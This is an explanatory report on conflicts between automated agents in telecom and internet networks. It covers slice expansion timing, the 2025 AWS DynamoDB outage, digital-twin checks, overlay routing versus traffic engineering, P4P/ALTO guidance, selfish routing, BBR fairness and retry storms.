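The survey by Wadud and colleagues finds the same gap across the field. Researchers have no shared set of labelled conflicts to test against, and nobody has followed implicit conflicts from detection through to a verified solution. Implicit conflicts, the type that best fits B's two agents, therefore have the least evidence. The experiments show that conflicts between correct programs can substantially reduce users' throughput, but not how often this happens in commercial networks.

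### A slice expansion that starves its neighbour

Timing alone can cause a conflict, as Janz and colleagues show with a worked example. In it, an operator enlarges a live network slice that guarantees very short delays. Suppose B does this for a factory, and the neighbouring slice, which carries the patient's consultation, has to give up some capacity.

Four automatic functions are involved, and each works correctly. The first manages the enlargement. The second, a radio loop, adjusts each slice's share of radio capacity within a fraction of a second. The third, a transport loop, recalculates routes and queue priorities in the network behind the base stations, which takes seconds to minutes. The fourth, admission control, decides how many sessions each slice may carry.

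The radio loop finishes first and soon takes capacity from the patient's slice. Admission control applies the factory's new, higher quota and lets more sessions in. The transport loop hasn't finished, so the extra traffic arrives under the old queue priorities. Until the new ones take effect, the patient's slice misses its delay target, and users at the edge of the cell get too little throughput. A few minutes later every setting matches the plan and the problem is gone, perhaps before anyone at B has opened a fault ticket.

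An engineer who read the four requests would find nothing wrong with them. The states before and after the change are both fine, so a test comparing only those two would also pass. B could avoid the dip by keeping the old quota until the transport loop finishes, but some part of B's system would need information about all four functions and how long each one takes. If another company runs the transport network, B may not know when the loop has finished.

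The example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how deep or how long such a dip would be in practice.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An ordering conflict between automated processes took down a large part of Amazon's cloud in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the disruption in the Northern Virginia region lasted from 11:48 p.m. on October 19 to 2:20 p.m. on October 20, Pacific time. The processes were conventional software without language models, and all of them belonged to Amazon.

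DynamoDB is a database service on which many other Amazon services rely. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into addresses. A process called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan of which addresses to publish. Three copies of another process, the Enactor, worked independently to put the plans into effect, so that the service could survive the loss of one or two. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in force. The outage then took four steps:

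1. One Enactor made its check, started work and ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of them and began a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
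4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was by then in use, and all the addresses for DynamoDB's main regional endpoint disappeared with it.

The deletion also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. All three Enactors had the same goal. The system ran three as a precaution against failure, but this particular race could not have occurred with only one.

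Amazon's engineers found the source in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but by then the automated system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its regular contact with many of them. It tried to re-establish contact with so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually slowed the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

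Later that morning, health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. The results alternated between failing and healthy, so the automation kept removing working capacity and putting it back. This was a conflict of effect between a fast process and a slow one, much like the slice expansion. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers switched off the automatic failover to keep the healthy capacity in service.

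Amazon owned every process and log in this case, but if two companies shared a network, neither would own them all. Agents built on language models may also be more prone to the original fault, because they can take many seconds between reading a setting and changing it, which leaves more time for the setting to change. A common protection is to repeat the check at the moment of writing, so the system refuses any change based on an old version.

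### Limits on what agents may do

Janz and colleagues recommend applying several remedies in a set order. An operator first limits the actions its agents may propose. It then uses a rule to choose among the remaining proposals, tests the choice on a digital twin, and checks the effect after making the change on the live network.

The limits can be permissions, prohibitions or a division of the resource. B might forbid its energy agent to switch off a band that carries a live video call, or guarantee each slice a minimum share of radio capacity. After the outage, AWS announced a similar limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit works even if nobody understands why the health checks are failing.

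Brach del Prever and colleagues screen xApps before they are deployed on the network. They run each xApp in a test environment and record how often it chooses each value of a setting and the resulting performance. For two xApps, they compare the cumulative distributions *F*₁ and *F*₂, which give the share of the time that a quantity stays at or below a value *x*. They measure disagreement by the largest gap, max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|, or by a second measure based on the area between the two curves. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The operator sets a tolerance, and the system adds xApps in order of priority, leaving out any that would exceed it. At a tolerance of 0.25, the first of their five random xApps could run with only one of the others.

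Limits fail when the harm comes from a combination of permitted actions. In the slice expansion, every function could stay within its own limits while the patient's slice ran short. Each limit is also a fixed policy that may conflict with a later intent. Strict limits can rule out useful combinations too. A throughput xApp and an energy xApp work well together at night, when traffic is light, and an operator that never runs both at once loses the savings. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, likewise find in simulation that two xApps can conflict in some conditions and coexist in others. They add that the main difficulty with screening in advance is profiling every application in every condition and combination. They propose instead a scheduler that learns which xApps to switch on as conditions change.

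### Rules for deciding between agents

The simplest rule is priority, as in the test with the three phones. It is fast and easy to explain, and it suits cases where one goal really does matter more. A weighted score is more flexible. The operator rates how well each possible action *a* serves each agent's goal, as *u*₁(*a*), *u*₂(*a*) and so on, and picks the action with the highest total *w*₁*u*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*a*) + …

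Setting the weights is difficult because B has to weigh a minute of smooth video against a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which is a business decision even if it looks like a technical setting. For the slice expansion, Janz and colleagues suggest weighting each slice by its revenue and by the penalties B would owe. Under that rule, the factory may well get priority over the patient every time. The scores are also predictions. The compromise in the 2024 handover study depended on knowing how transmit power affects each measure, and Cinemre and colleagues doubt that operators can predict this reliably when users move and traffic changes.

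Sometimes it's better to leave a conflict alone. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) compares the loss from doing nothing with the burden of intervening plus the loss that would remain afterwards. In a simulation for *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026), a selective method intervened 30% less often than a fixed priority rule and still improved the performance measures involved.

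All of these rules need someone with the authority to apply them, which within one controller is the operator. According to the survey by Wadud and colleagues, no O-RAN specification covers conflicts between separate controllers, so resolving them depends on management interfaces or on agreements between operators. Janz and colleagues find a similar gap in another IETF draft, which defines an interface for network agents to communicate but barely covers what happens when two agents using it conflict. Companies without a common authority can still settle conflicts through bargaining or pricing, though this helps more with scarce capacity than with disagreements about goals.

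### Trials on a digital twin

A trial on a digital twin can reveal conflicts that nobody spotted in the requests. Trials are the natural remedy for conflicts of effect, but how well they work depends on how closely the twin matches the network.

*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of a poor match between the twin and the network in a simulation of seven cells with 42 users. On the central cell, an energy xApp requested a transmit power of 10 dBm and a coverage xApp requested 46 dBm. A deciding program could choose either value or one of 19 steps in between. It used the twin to predict each option's score, defined as throughput minus a weight times the power used.

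Throughput stayed roughly level at low power, dipped about three-quarters of the way up the scale, where interference with neighbouring cells was strong, and partly recovered near the top. A compromise between two requested power levels can therefore give lower throughput than either one.

The team then gave the twin an incorrect value for the neighbouring cells' transmit power. A program that always followed the twin made the best choice when the twin was accurate. When the twin assumed ten times the real power, an error of 10 decibels, the same program scored an average of 11.19 points below the best choice. Total throughput was about 53 megabits per second.

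After each action, a second program compared the twin's predicted score with the real one and updated a running average of the error. The old average had a weight of 0.7 and the new error 0.3. Once the average reached 1, the program stopped following the twin and returned to the setting that had scored best so far on the live network. At the same error of 10 decibels, it lost only 0.55 points and kept throughput at about 64 megabits per second. The advantage largely disappeared when the team gave energy a much higher weight, because the faulty twin happened to push the power down towards the best value.

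This is good evidence for checking a twin continuously, but the test conditions favoured the method. Each run began with ten steps with a perfect twin, so the program had a good setting to return to. The best setting also had to change slowly. The "live network" was the same simulator as the twin, with only the neighbours' power altered, whereas a real twin will be wrong in many ways at once. The team also chose the threshold of 1 because it gave the lowest losses in the reported runs, which probably makes the result look a little too good.

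The method also assumes that the twin can evaluate all 21 options before the next decision is due. Cinemre and colleagues doubt that operators can test every proposed value this way within an xApp's time limits. For the slice expansion, the twin would have to reproduce how long each loop takes as well as its final result. A twin of B's network that leaves out company A's assistant won't show how the assistant reacts to the change.

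### Impact checks and rollback

Some conflicts will get past the twin, so the operator also has to compare performance before and after a change, restore the last configuration known to work if performance has dropped, and alert a person. This may be the first chance to notice an implicit conflict, since by definition nobody had recorded the connection.

The weakness of this approach is that it responds only after the harm has begun. If B takes two minutes to notice the fall in quality and undo the change, the patient and the doctor have already had two minutes of poor service, and in a more critical service that could be too long. It can also be hard to tell which change was responsible, because several agents may have acted in the same few seconds while traffic was rising for unrelated reasons. Wadud and colleagues report in their survey that there is little research on checking the result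 after a conflict has supposedly been settled.

Restoring an old configuration is also risky. In the Amazon outage, an old plan accidentally overwrote a newer one, and a rollback does the same thing deliberately. A safe system has to distinguish a deliberate rollback from a delayed command that is no longer valid. It must also keep the earlier configuration available, whereas Amazon's clean-up had deleted the plan in use.

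Reversing a change may not undo its effects, because other agents may have already adjusted to it. Suppose B moves the patient's call to a new band, and A's assistant responds to the better connection by raising the picture resolution. If B then moves the call back, the old band has to carry more data than before, and B has no way to restore A's settings.

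## When application agents and network agents react to each other

Company A's assistant raised the picture resolution because operator B had improved the connection. If an application and a network keep adapting to each other, their control loops become one larger loop that neither company designed.

### How the loop closes

Suppose A's video service can send calls through either of two relay servers, one on a northern route across B's network and one on a southern route. One pass through the joint loop goes like this:

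1. A's software measures the delay on both routes and finds the northern one slower.
2. It moves some calls to the southern relay.
3. The load falls on the northern route and rises on the southern one.
4. B's routing agent measures the new load and moves other customers' traffic north.
5. The delays change again, and A's software takes its next measurement.

One patient's call is far too small to affect B's routing. The loop matters when a lot of traffic responds together, for example when A runs thousands of calls at once and one program chooses the relay for all of them.

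Traffic swings back and forth in this example, but a joint loop can also push in one direction. If A's assistant lowers the picture resolution and B's energy agent then switches off equipment, the picture may break up again, and the assistant then lowers the resolution further. This stops only when the assistant reaches its lowest setting or the energy agent has nothing left that it is allowed to switch off.

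### A numerical illustration

The numbers here are invented to show how swings arise. Let *e*(*t*) be the imbalance between the two routes at step *t*. When *e* is 10, the northern route carries 10 units more traffic than the southern one, and when *e* is −10 it carries 10 units less. An agent measures the imbalance and shifts traffic to correct it. The gain *g* is the size of its correction relative to the imbalance it measured, so

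*e*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *g*)*e*(*t*)

An agent with a gain of *g* = 1 balances the routes in one step. With *g* = 1.2 it overcorrects by a fifth, so an imbalance of 10 becomes −2 and then 0.4. The traffic still settles, as it does for any gain between 0 and 2.

Now suppose A's application agent and B's network agent both have a gain of 1.2. Each passes its tests when it runs alone. If both measure the imbalance of 10 at the same moment, each removes 12, and the imbalance becomes −14. Their combined gain is 2.4, so every step multiplies the imbalance by −1.4, and the next value is 19.6. If they take turns, and each measures after the other's change has taken effect, the imbalance shrinks just as it does with one agent.

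| Step | One agent, or two taking turns | Two agents at once | One agent with a measurement one step old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 | −14 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −27.4 | −11.6 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 38.4 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −53.8 | 19.1 |

The last column shows that delay can cause the same trouble with only one agent. At step 2 the agent acts on the old reading of 10, which it has already corrected, and removes 12 again. The traffic settles only if the gain is below 1 when the measurement is one step old, or below about 0.62 when it is two steps old.

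Turn-taking can also fail when measurements are delayed. If B's agent acts after A's but uses a reading from before A's change, the imbalance still goes to −14. Turn-taking works only if each agent's measurement includes the other's last change.

Smaller steps help even when nobody coordinates the timing. Two agents with gains of 0.6 have a combined gain of 1.2 and settle even if they always act at the same time. But an agent that can't detect the others can't determine how small its steps need to be. Ten agents acting at once would each need a gain below 0.2, and an agent with a gain that low takes about 11 steps to remove 90% of an imbalance when it is the only one acting.

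Real swings stop growing once all the traffic that can move is on one route. The illustration also assumes that both agents have the same goal, an imbalance of zero. Applications and operators usually have different goals, so the traffic may not settle even when the agents take well-timed turns.

### Overlay routing against traffic engineering

The closest established evidence comes from research on internet routing in the early 2000s. In an overlay, computers in different places forward one another's data, so an application can send traffic through a third computer when the normal route is slow. Network operators also periodically recalculate routes to keep links from overloading, which is called traffic engineering. Both use conventional software without language models.

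Qiu, Yang and colleagues, in *On Selfish Routing in Internet-Like Environments* (2003), simulated users and a network operator's routing program reacting to each other. They used the real backbone of a large operator, with about a hundred routers, as well as published maps of nine other networks and some artificial ones. In each round, the operator's program took the current traffic between every pair of places. It gave each link a penalty that rose faster the fuller the link got, and calculated routes that kept the total penalty low. The users then picked new detours to reduce their own delay, which changed the traffic that the program had just planned for.

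The outcome depended on how finely the operator could control its routes. OSPF is a routing method that gives each link a weight and sends traffic along the path with the lowest total. When users and the operator both adapted under OSPF, in 50 rounds on a map of Sprint's network, the average delay and the load on the busiest link could both end up worse than when only one side adapted. Users could detour around most of the operator's changes. The operator's main way to influence them was to give a link such a high weight that no one used it, which removed capacity that everyone needed.

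MPLS, a method that lets an operator split traffic among paths in any proportion, did much better. The network's cost came close to the best that traffic engineering could achieve without selfish users, and delay was only slightly higher than when the users adapted to fixed routes. But the simulation gave the operator perfect knowledge of the traffic. A real operator has to estimate it, and users who keep changing their routes make that harder.

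Qiu and colleagues also had the operator average its traffic estimates over several rounds, which is one way to take smaller steps. The averaging made little difference to performance. Smaller steps can fix overshooting, but they don't give an operator finer control over its links or make its goals match those of its users.

### One large overlay against one operator

That study assumed countless tiny users, each choosing a route independently. *Understanding the Interaction Between Overlay Routing and Traffic Engineering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2004) instead models a single large overlay under central control, like the one run by the content-delivery company Akamai. This is closer to company A, which uses one program to manage many calls.

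The two sides took turns, and each calculated its best response to the other's last move. For a link *a* with capacity *C*ₐ and total load *l*ₐ, of which *o*ₐ belongs to the overlay, their costs were:

- operator: the sum over all links of *l*ₐ/(*C*ₐ − *l*ₐ)
- overlay: the sum over all links of *o*ₐ/(*C*ₐ − *l*ₐ)

Both costs rise steeply as a link fills up. The only difference is that the overlay counts the delay to its own traffic and ignores the delay it causes everyone else. (The experiments used a simplified version of these formulas made of straight-line segments.)

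The team ran the game for 100 turns on an invented nine-node network and on a 14-node model of a large operator's network. The table compares the costs with those at the start, when the overlay made no routing choices of its own.

| Network | Overlay's share of traffic | Operator's cost | Overlay's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 nodes | 60% | 35.9% higher on average | 1% lower on average |
| 14 nodes | 8.1% | 3.5% higher on average, 12% at the peak | 52.1% lower on average |
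| 14 nodes | 10.8% | 3% higher on average | 3% higher at the last turn |

On the nine-node network, the costs were still fluctuating at the end. The application and network agents both acted on complete, up-to-date information, so the fluctuations came from their different goals.

In the last row, the overlay made its best available move at every turn and still finished worse off than if it had done nothing. A three-node example in the same report shows how this happens. The overlay shifts traffic to a path that is faster under the operator's current routes. The operator then reroutes to improve performance across the whole network, which increases the overlay's delay. They continue until neither can improve by moving alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium, but the overlay can be worse off there than when it started.

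Zhang and colleagues also prove that the overlay can never lower the operator's cost if the operator controls its routes exactly. The operator could itself create any traffic pattern that the overlay creates with its relays, so the operator's own best solution is at least as good. In the experiments, the operator lost most when the overlay carried about half of all traffic. Raising each link's capacity from 18 units to 20 weakened the effect, because a network with spare capacity has more ways to reach a low cost.

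The published conference paper, *On the interaction between overlay routing and underlay routing* (2005) by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, reports the same pattern of cost increases and oscillations. Qiu's team, by contrast, had good results with MPLS. The difference may arise because a coordinated overlay probably behaves differently from a crowd of small users, but the two teams also used different networks and traffic, so the comparison can't isolate the reason. Each team simulated a single operator's network.

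### Small moves and good predictions

Real overlays rarely have information about a network's capacities or the volume of its other traffic, but they can measure delay. The 2004 report compares two ways of using that measurement.

One overlay measures the available paths once and moves all its traffic to the fastest. In a three-node example where every link had a capacity of 10, the overlay had 8 units to place and other customers were already sending 8 units between two of the nodes. The chosen path slowed when the overlay's traffic arrived. The actual delay was far above the overlay's prediction and varied widely from turn to turn.

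The other overlay moves a little traffic, measures again, and moves a little more. This provably settles in a simple three-node network. In larger networks it can reduce the swings, but in many cases they continue, and the extra measurements add traffic.

An overlay can also end the swings by predicting the operator's response, choosing routes that account for it, and then keeping those routes fixed. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the nine-node network at five levels of link capacity. In four of the five cases, the overlay's cost was lower than its average under turn-taking, and in two of those it was 35% and 50% lower. But to predict the operator this well, the overlay needs the operator's algorithm, a map of its network, and figures on other customers' traffic. B is unlikely to give A any of these. A later paper, *Resolving Cross-Layer Conflict Between Overlay Routing and Traffic Engineering*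 (2009), develops such strategies for a side with incomplete information.

### Guidance from the operator: P4P and ALTO

A simpler solution is for the operator to tell applications what it prefers before they choose. Xie, Yang and colleagues proposed this in *P4P* (2008) for peer-to-peer file sharing, where a program can choose which of many users' computers to fetch each piece of a file from. They worried about the same loop, in which an operator plans routes around current traffic and file-sharing programs then adapt in ways that undermine the plan.

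Under P4P, the operator runs a server called an iTracker. The operator groups its customers into areas, labels each area with a code that doesn't reveal its location, and gives each pair of areas a "virtual cost". A file-sharing program looks up its user's area and prefers partners with a low virtual cost, as far as its own needs allow. To relieve a link, the operator raises the virtual cost of the pairs that use it. The operator can do this without knowing how the program works or giving it the network's layout. If the iTracker fails, downloads continue but become less efficient.

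An early field test of P4P used network maps from Verizon and Telefónica. Two similar groups of users downloaded the same 20-megabyte video, one with P4P and one without. With P4P, download times improved by about 20% on average, and the data crossed an average of 0.89 backbone links in Verizon's network instead of 5.5. The proportion of file sharing that stayed local rose from 6% to 58%, according to the University of Washington's *The 160-mile download diet* (2008).

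A larger trial took place on the network of the US cable operator Comcast from July 2 to July 17, 2008. *Comcast's ISP Experiences in a Proactive Network Provider Participation for P2P (P4P)* (Griffiths, Livingood and colleagues, 2009) describes how the software randomly assigned users to groups with different kinds of guidance. Users of all the participating operators completed about a million downloads during the trial.

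| Guidance | Average download speed for Comcast customers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (random partners) | 255 kilobits per second | n/a |
| Detailed map, 1,182 areas | 402 kilobits per second | +57% |
| Coarse map, standard weights from Yale | 464 kilobits per second | +82% |
| Coarse map, 22 areas, Comcast's own weights | 471 kilobits per second | +85% |

Guidance also cut the traffic entering Comcast from other networks by an average of 80% and the traffic leaving it by 34%. The detailed map did worse than the coarse one, which the team attributed to downloads staying too local. Comcast therefore got better results by revealing less about its network. Yale's standard weights worked almost as well as Comcast's private priorities.

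The trial covered a single 21-megabyte file and one file-sharing program. Staff of Comcast, Yale and Pando, the company that made the program, wrote the report, although an outside firm also analysed the data for Comcast. A bigger gap for the problem of coupled loops is that both trials measured speed and traffic volumes, but neither reported whether the operator's routing became more stable. Guidance could even cause new swings. If every application moves at once to the area the operator rates best, the operator has to lower that area's rating, and then the applications may all leave together. Delay and step size matter with guidance just as they do without it.

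The IETF turned the idea into a standard, *Application-Layer Traffic Optimization (ALTO) Protocol* (Alimi, Penno and colleagues, 2014), which gives applications the operator's view of the network. *Application-Layer Traffic Optimization (ALTO) Deployment Considerations* (Stiemerling, Kiesel and colleagues, 2016) describes ALTO as guidance for any application, not just file sharing, that has to choose among several computers offering the same thing. This would include A's choice between two relay servers.

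A related system called Flow Director has been in everyday operation since 2017, linking a large internet provider with a major content company. It recommends where the content company's traffic should enter the provider's network. By 2019 it could influence the entry point of more than 10% of the provider's traffic, according to APNIC's *Steering hyper-giants’ traffic at scale* (2020). Pujol, Poese and colleagues (2019) found in *Steering Hyper-Giants’ Traffic at Scale* that the content company followed the recommendations very closely, and that its traffic's excess load on the provider's long-distance links fell by 15%. Lachos (2021) presented the system and experience with ALTO to the IETF in *Deployment experience update*.

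These results are more convincing than a two-week trial because they come from two companies doing ordinary business over two years. However, the team that built the system also evaluated it. The two companies had also agreed to work together, and no such agreement covers a phone assistant that joins B's network for an afternoon.

### Reasons to withhold or distort information

Guidance works only if operators are willing to give it. Carballo González, Chergui and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum*, note that sharing the state of a network can conflict with competition between operators, rules on where data may go, and a company's internal policies. Network layouts, traffic patterns and spare capacity are all sensitive. P4P used coded areas to address this concern, and the Comcast trial suggests that the loss of detail need not make guidance much less useful.

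Applications also hold private information. If A tells B that a patient will need steady video at three o'clock, B can plan ahead, but it also learns something about the patient's afternoon. P4P avoids much of this problem by sending information mainly from the operator to the application. In the Comcast trial, the iTracker gave out network information and had no way to find out which file anyone was downloading. With this approach, B still has to infer what A will do next.

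Either side may also mislead the other. A virtual cost can represent congestion or money. Comcast's detailed map ranked networks with which it exchanges traffic for free ahead of those it has to pay. That is a legitimate preference, but an application that sees only the final number can't tell whether it is avoiding a slow link or an expensive one. B could steer A's calls onto a cheap route with more delay, and A could exaggerate its needs to get a better route. The trials offer little evidence on this because all the participants had chosen to cooperate.

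An application can protect itself by checking the guidance against its own experience. In the Comcast trial, the software chose 90% of each user's initial partners according to the guidance and 10% at random. If A sent a small share of its calls over routes that B did not recommend, it would notice when B's advice regularly led to worse picture quality. A couldn't prove that B was being dishonest, because B's information might be out of date.

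### Experiments with language-model agents

Some recent experiments put language-model agents on the network side of this loop. Carballo González and colleagues modelled two agents that negotiate over a network's capacity. One manages a slice for safety-critical vehicle traffic, which needs delays kept to about 10 milliseconds, and the other manages a slice for ordinary high-speed data. The slices share 550 megabits per second of radio capacity and the processing power of a nearby data centre. Both agents run on Gemini 3 Flash, test their proposals on digital twins, and have up to five rounds to agree.

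The team compared agents that plan for average conditions with a setup in which the vehicle-side agent plans for rare bad cases. The vehicle slice met its delay target either way. Planning for bad cases cut the worst delays on the data slice from about 77 milliseconds to 49 and raised the median energy saving from about 3.5% to more than 5.5%.

In the negotiation, application providers state their needs at the start, and then the network's agents divide the capacity. No application measures the result and changes its traffic in response, so the experiment can't show whether the two sides would reach a stable state. The same team also designed both agents and gave them a common scoring method, which A and B would not have. The paper lists the stability of decisions among many agents as an open problem.

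*LLM Enabled Multi-Agent System for 6G Networks* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects the two sides more directly. The agents it describes run on users' devices and nearby servers, and they call network functions as tools, for example to decide where a computation should run. But this is a single system in which a main agent hands out parts of one job, and there is no separate operator with its own goals.

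The case for expecting trouble between A's agents and B's therefore rests mainly on the routing studies. Their mechanism should carry over because it depends on two controllers adjusting the same load, however each makes its decisions. The percentages probably won't, because they come from small simulated networks in which both sides calculated exact best responses, and a radio cell differs from a backbone in many ways. The finding about traffic share is a more useful guide. An overlay with only 8% of the traffic caused noticeable swings in the operator's cost, so a popular assistant might affect a network well before it carries most of the traffic.

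Language-model agents might also do better than the old overlays, because they can ask the other side what it plans to do or work out that their own last move caused the change they are seeing. Neither experiment tested this between independently built agents.

The agents' relative speeds could reduce or increase the risk. If A's agent takes several seconds to decide and B's radio loop adjusts in a fraction of a second, the loop will usually settle before A acts again, much as if they were taking turns. The agents that manage slices work on timescales of more than a second, closer to A's pace, so they and A's agent are each more likely to act on a measurement taken before the other's last change.

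## Competition for shared capacity

Company A's agents and operator B's agents can settle into a stable pattern that still wastes capacity. The usual cause is contention, in which several agents draw on one limited resource. Like the overlays in the routing studies, each agent ignores the harm its use does to the others. In the video consultation, contention can occur on B's radio cell, company C's servers and the clinic's booking site.

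### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures this waste as the total cost when all users choose for themselves, divided by the lowest total cost a planner could achieve. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) illustrates it with Pigou's example, in which two routes connect the same two places. A very large number of users, each a tiny share of the traffic, must make the trip. The first route always takes one hour. The second takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of the traffic using it.

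The second route is never slower than the first, so selfish users all take it. Then *x* = 1, everyone needs an hour, and the total cost is 1. A planner would minimise

(1 − *x*) · 1 + *x* · *x* = 1 − *x* + *x*²

which is lowest at *x* = 1/2. Half the users then take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes, so the total is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The price of anarchy is 1/0.75, or 4/3.

The planner's split makes half the users faster and nobody slower, but it won't last without enforcement. Anyone on the slow route can save almost half an hour by switching, and the delay this causes falls on everyone already on the other route.

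Roughgarden and Tardos proved that when users each choose their own fastest route, the total delay can reach but not exceed 4/3 of the minimum possible. This holds for a network of any shape, provided that the delay on each link is *ax* + *b*, where *x* is the traffic on that link and neither *a* nor *b* is negative. They also assume that each user controls a negligible share of the traffic and knows the delays exactly, that the total amount of traffic is fixed, and that users have settled on their routes.

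The assumption that delay rises in a straight line with traffic is the one most likely to fail on a real network, where delay often rises sharply as a link fills up. If the second route takes *x*¹⁰ hours, the total delay for selfish users is still 1, but a planner would put 79% of them on that route and cut the total to 0.28. The ratio is then about 3.5, and higher powers raise it without limit. A weaker guarantee still applies if delay never falls as traffic grows. The total delay of selfish traffic is then no more than that of the best possible routing of twice as much traffic. This also holds for a few large users, such as company A with its thousands of calls, if they can split their traffic among routes, but it fails if each has to send everything along one route.

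Extra capacity can make matters worse. In another of their examples, every user needs 1.5 hours to cross the network. Adding a shortcut that takes no time raises this to 2 hours, because everyone then uses the two links that slow down under load.

The loss from selfish routing also depends on how busy the network is. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) calculates the ratio for a model of the roads of Sioux Falls. It is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, rises above 1 in moderate traffic, and falls back towards 1 in very heavy traffic, when the roads are jammed but a planner couldn't do much better. The paper also constructs a three-link network where selfish routing is inefficient at every traffic level.

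### Unequal shares between different designs

Programs that share a link often use different congestion control rules, which set how fast they send, whereas the users in Pigou's example are all alike. Two older methods, Reno and Cubic, speed up until packets are lost and then slow down. Google's BBR, introduced in 2016 and later the default for YouTube, sets its speed from estimates of the available bandwidth and the shortest round-trip time. All three are conventional software without language models.

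In *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) ran one BBR connection against 16 Cubic connections on a laboratory link of 10 megabits per second. BBR took about 40% of the capacity, and the Cubic connections got less than 4% each on average. An equal split would have given each connection about 6%.

In one of every eight round trips, BBR sends 25% faster than its current bandwidth estimate. The link overflows and packets get lost. The Cubic connections slow down, but the first version of BBR doesn't react to losses. Because more of its own packets got through, it raises its estimate. This continues until BBR reaches its cap on data in transit, which is twice its estimated bandwidth times its estimated round-trip time.

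A short calculation gives the size of its share. Let *p* be the share of the link that the older connections hold, *c* the link's capacity, and *q* the length of the queue, which is full. BBR's bandwidth is (1 − *p*)*c*. When it pauses to measure the round trip, the others' packets are still in the queue and take *pq*/*c* to clear. The cap is therefore

2 · (1 − *p*)*c* · *pq*/*c* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

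BBR's own data in the queue is (1 − *p*)*q*, which equals the cap when *p* = 1/2. One BBR connection can thus take half the link, however many connections it competes with. Its pauses for measurement reduce its average share to about 40%. Google's engineers had added the cap as a safety measure for delayed acknowledgements, but it also determined how the link was divided.

Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues at Google listed low throughput for competing Reno and Cubic connections among the problems with BBR's first version in their 2019 slides, *BBR v2*. The second version responds to packet loss. The third, from 2023, keeps testing for more bandwidth until losses pass a threshold. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compared all three versions on a wired testbed with long, steady downloads, and *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) compared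 them over Wi-Fi.

| Version | Against a single Cubic connection, wired (Sarpkaya and colleagues) | Against Cubic over Wi-Fi (*TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6*) |
|---|---|---|
| BBRv1 | More than its fair share with short queues, less with long ones | Often above 7.5 megabits per second, with Cubic below 5 |
| BBRv2 | Less than its fair share | Sometimes below 2 megabits per second |
| BBRv3 | Close to its fair share with short queues, less with long ones | Large swings, one near 7.5 while the other drops to 2 or 3 |

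Sarpkaya and colleagues also cite a study in which BBRv3 crowded out Cubic even with a short queue. They think the longer round trip in that study explains the difference. So no single figure can describe how fair BBR is.

The same thing could happen to two assistants on B's cell. A's video software might take several times as much capacity as a rival's, even if neither company intended it, and a routine update could then give the rival the larger share.

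### Retries that multiply

Programs usually retry failed requests, which is sensible if the fault is temporary, but when the cause is overload, every retry adds to it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, describes three layers of software above an overloaded database. Each layer retries a failed request up to three times, making up to four attempts in all. One user action can therefore produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database.

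The figure of 64 is a worst case in which every attempt fails, as may happen when a database is badly overloaded. An agent can add another layer of retries. If the clinic's booking tool returns an error and the language model in A's assistant calls it again, up to four calls in all, the maximum becomes 256.

Retries alone can also sustain an overload. In Google's example, a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second receives 10,100. Clients retry the 100 failed requests a second later, on top of the normal load, so 200 fail, then 300. Even a drop in new requests to 9,000 per second may not end the overload, because the server can be spending much of its capacity on requests that will fail anyway. It may also process requests whose senders have already given up, such as one with a ten-second deadline that has waited eleven seconds in a queue.

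### How much load crawlers and agents create

Crawlers collect pages in bulk to train models or build search indexes. User-facing agents, which Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) calls "user action" bots, fetch pages for one person's task. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, so its counts are among the best available, though they cover only its own customers.

User-action crawling grew more than 15-fold during 2025, but from a low base, according to Cloudflare (2025). AI bots other than Google's main crawler together made an average of 4.2% of requests for web pages that year, ranging from 2.4% to 6.4% (Search Engine Journal). Google's main crawler, which serves both search and AI training, made another 4.5%. People made 43.5%, and automated systems unrelated to AI made 47.9%, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* (2025).

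Most AI crawling is for training, which made up 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). Crawlers that mix training, search and agent use accounted for more than 36%. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, puts search and user action together at 11.92% of AI crawler requests in the third quarter, up from 3.14% a year earlier. Requests made for a particular user are therefore growing quickly but remain a small part of the load.

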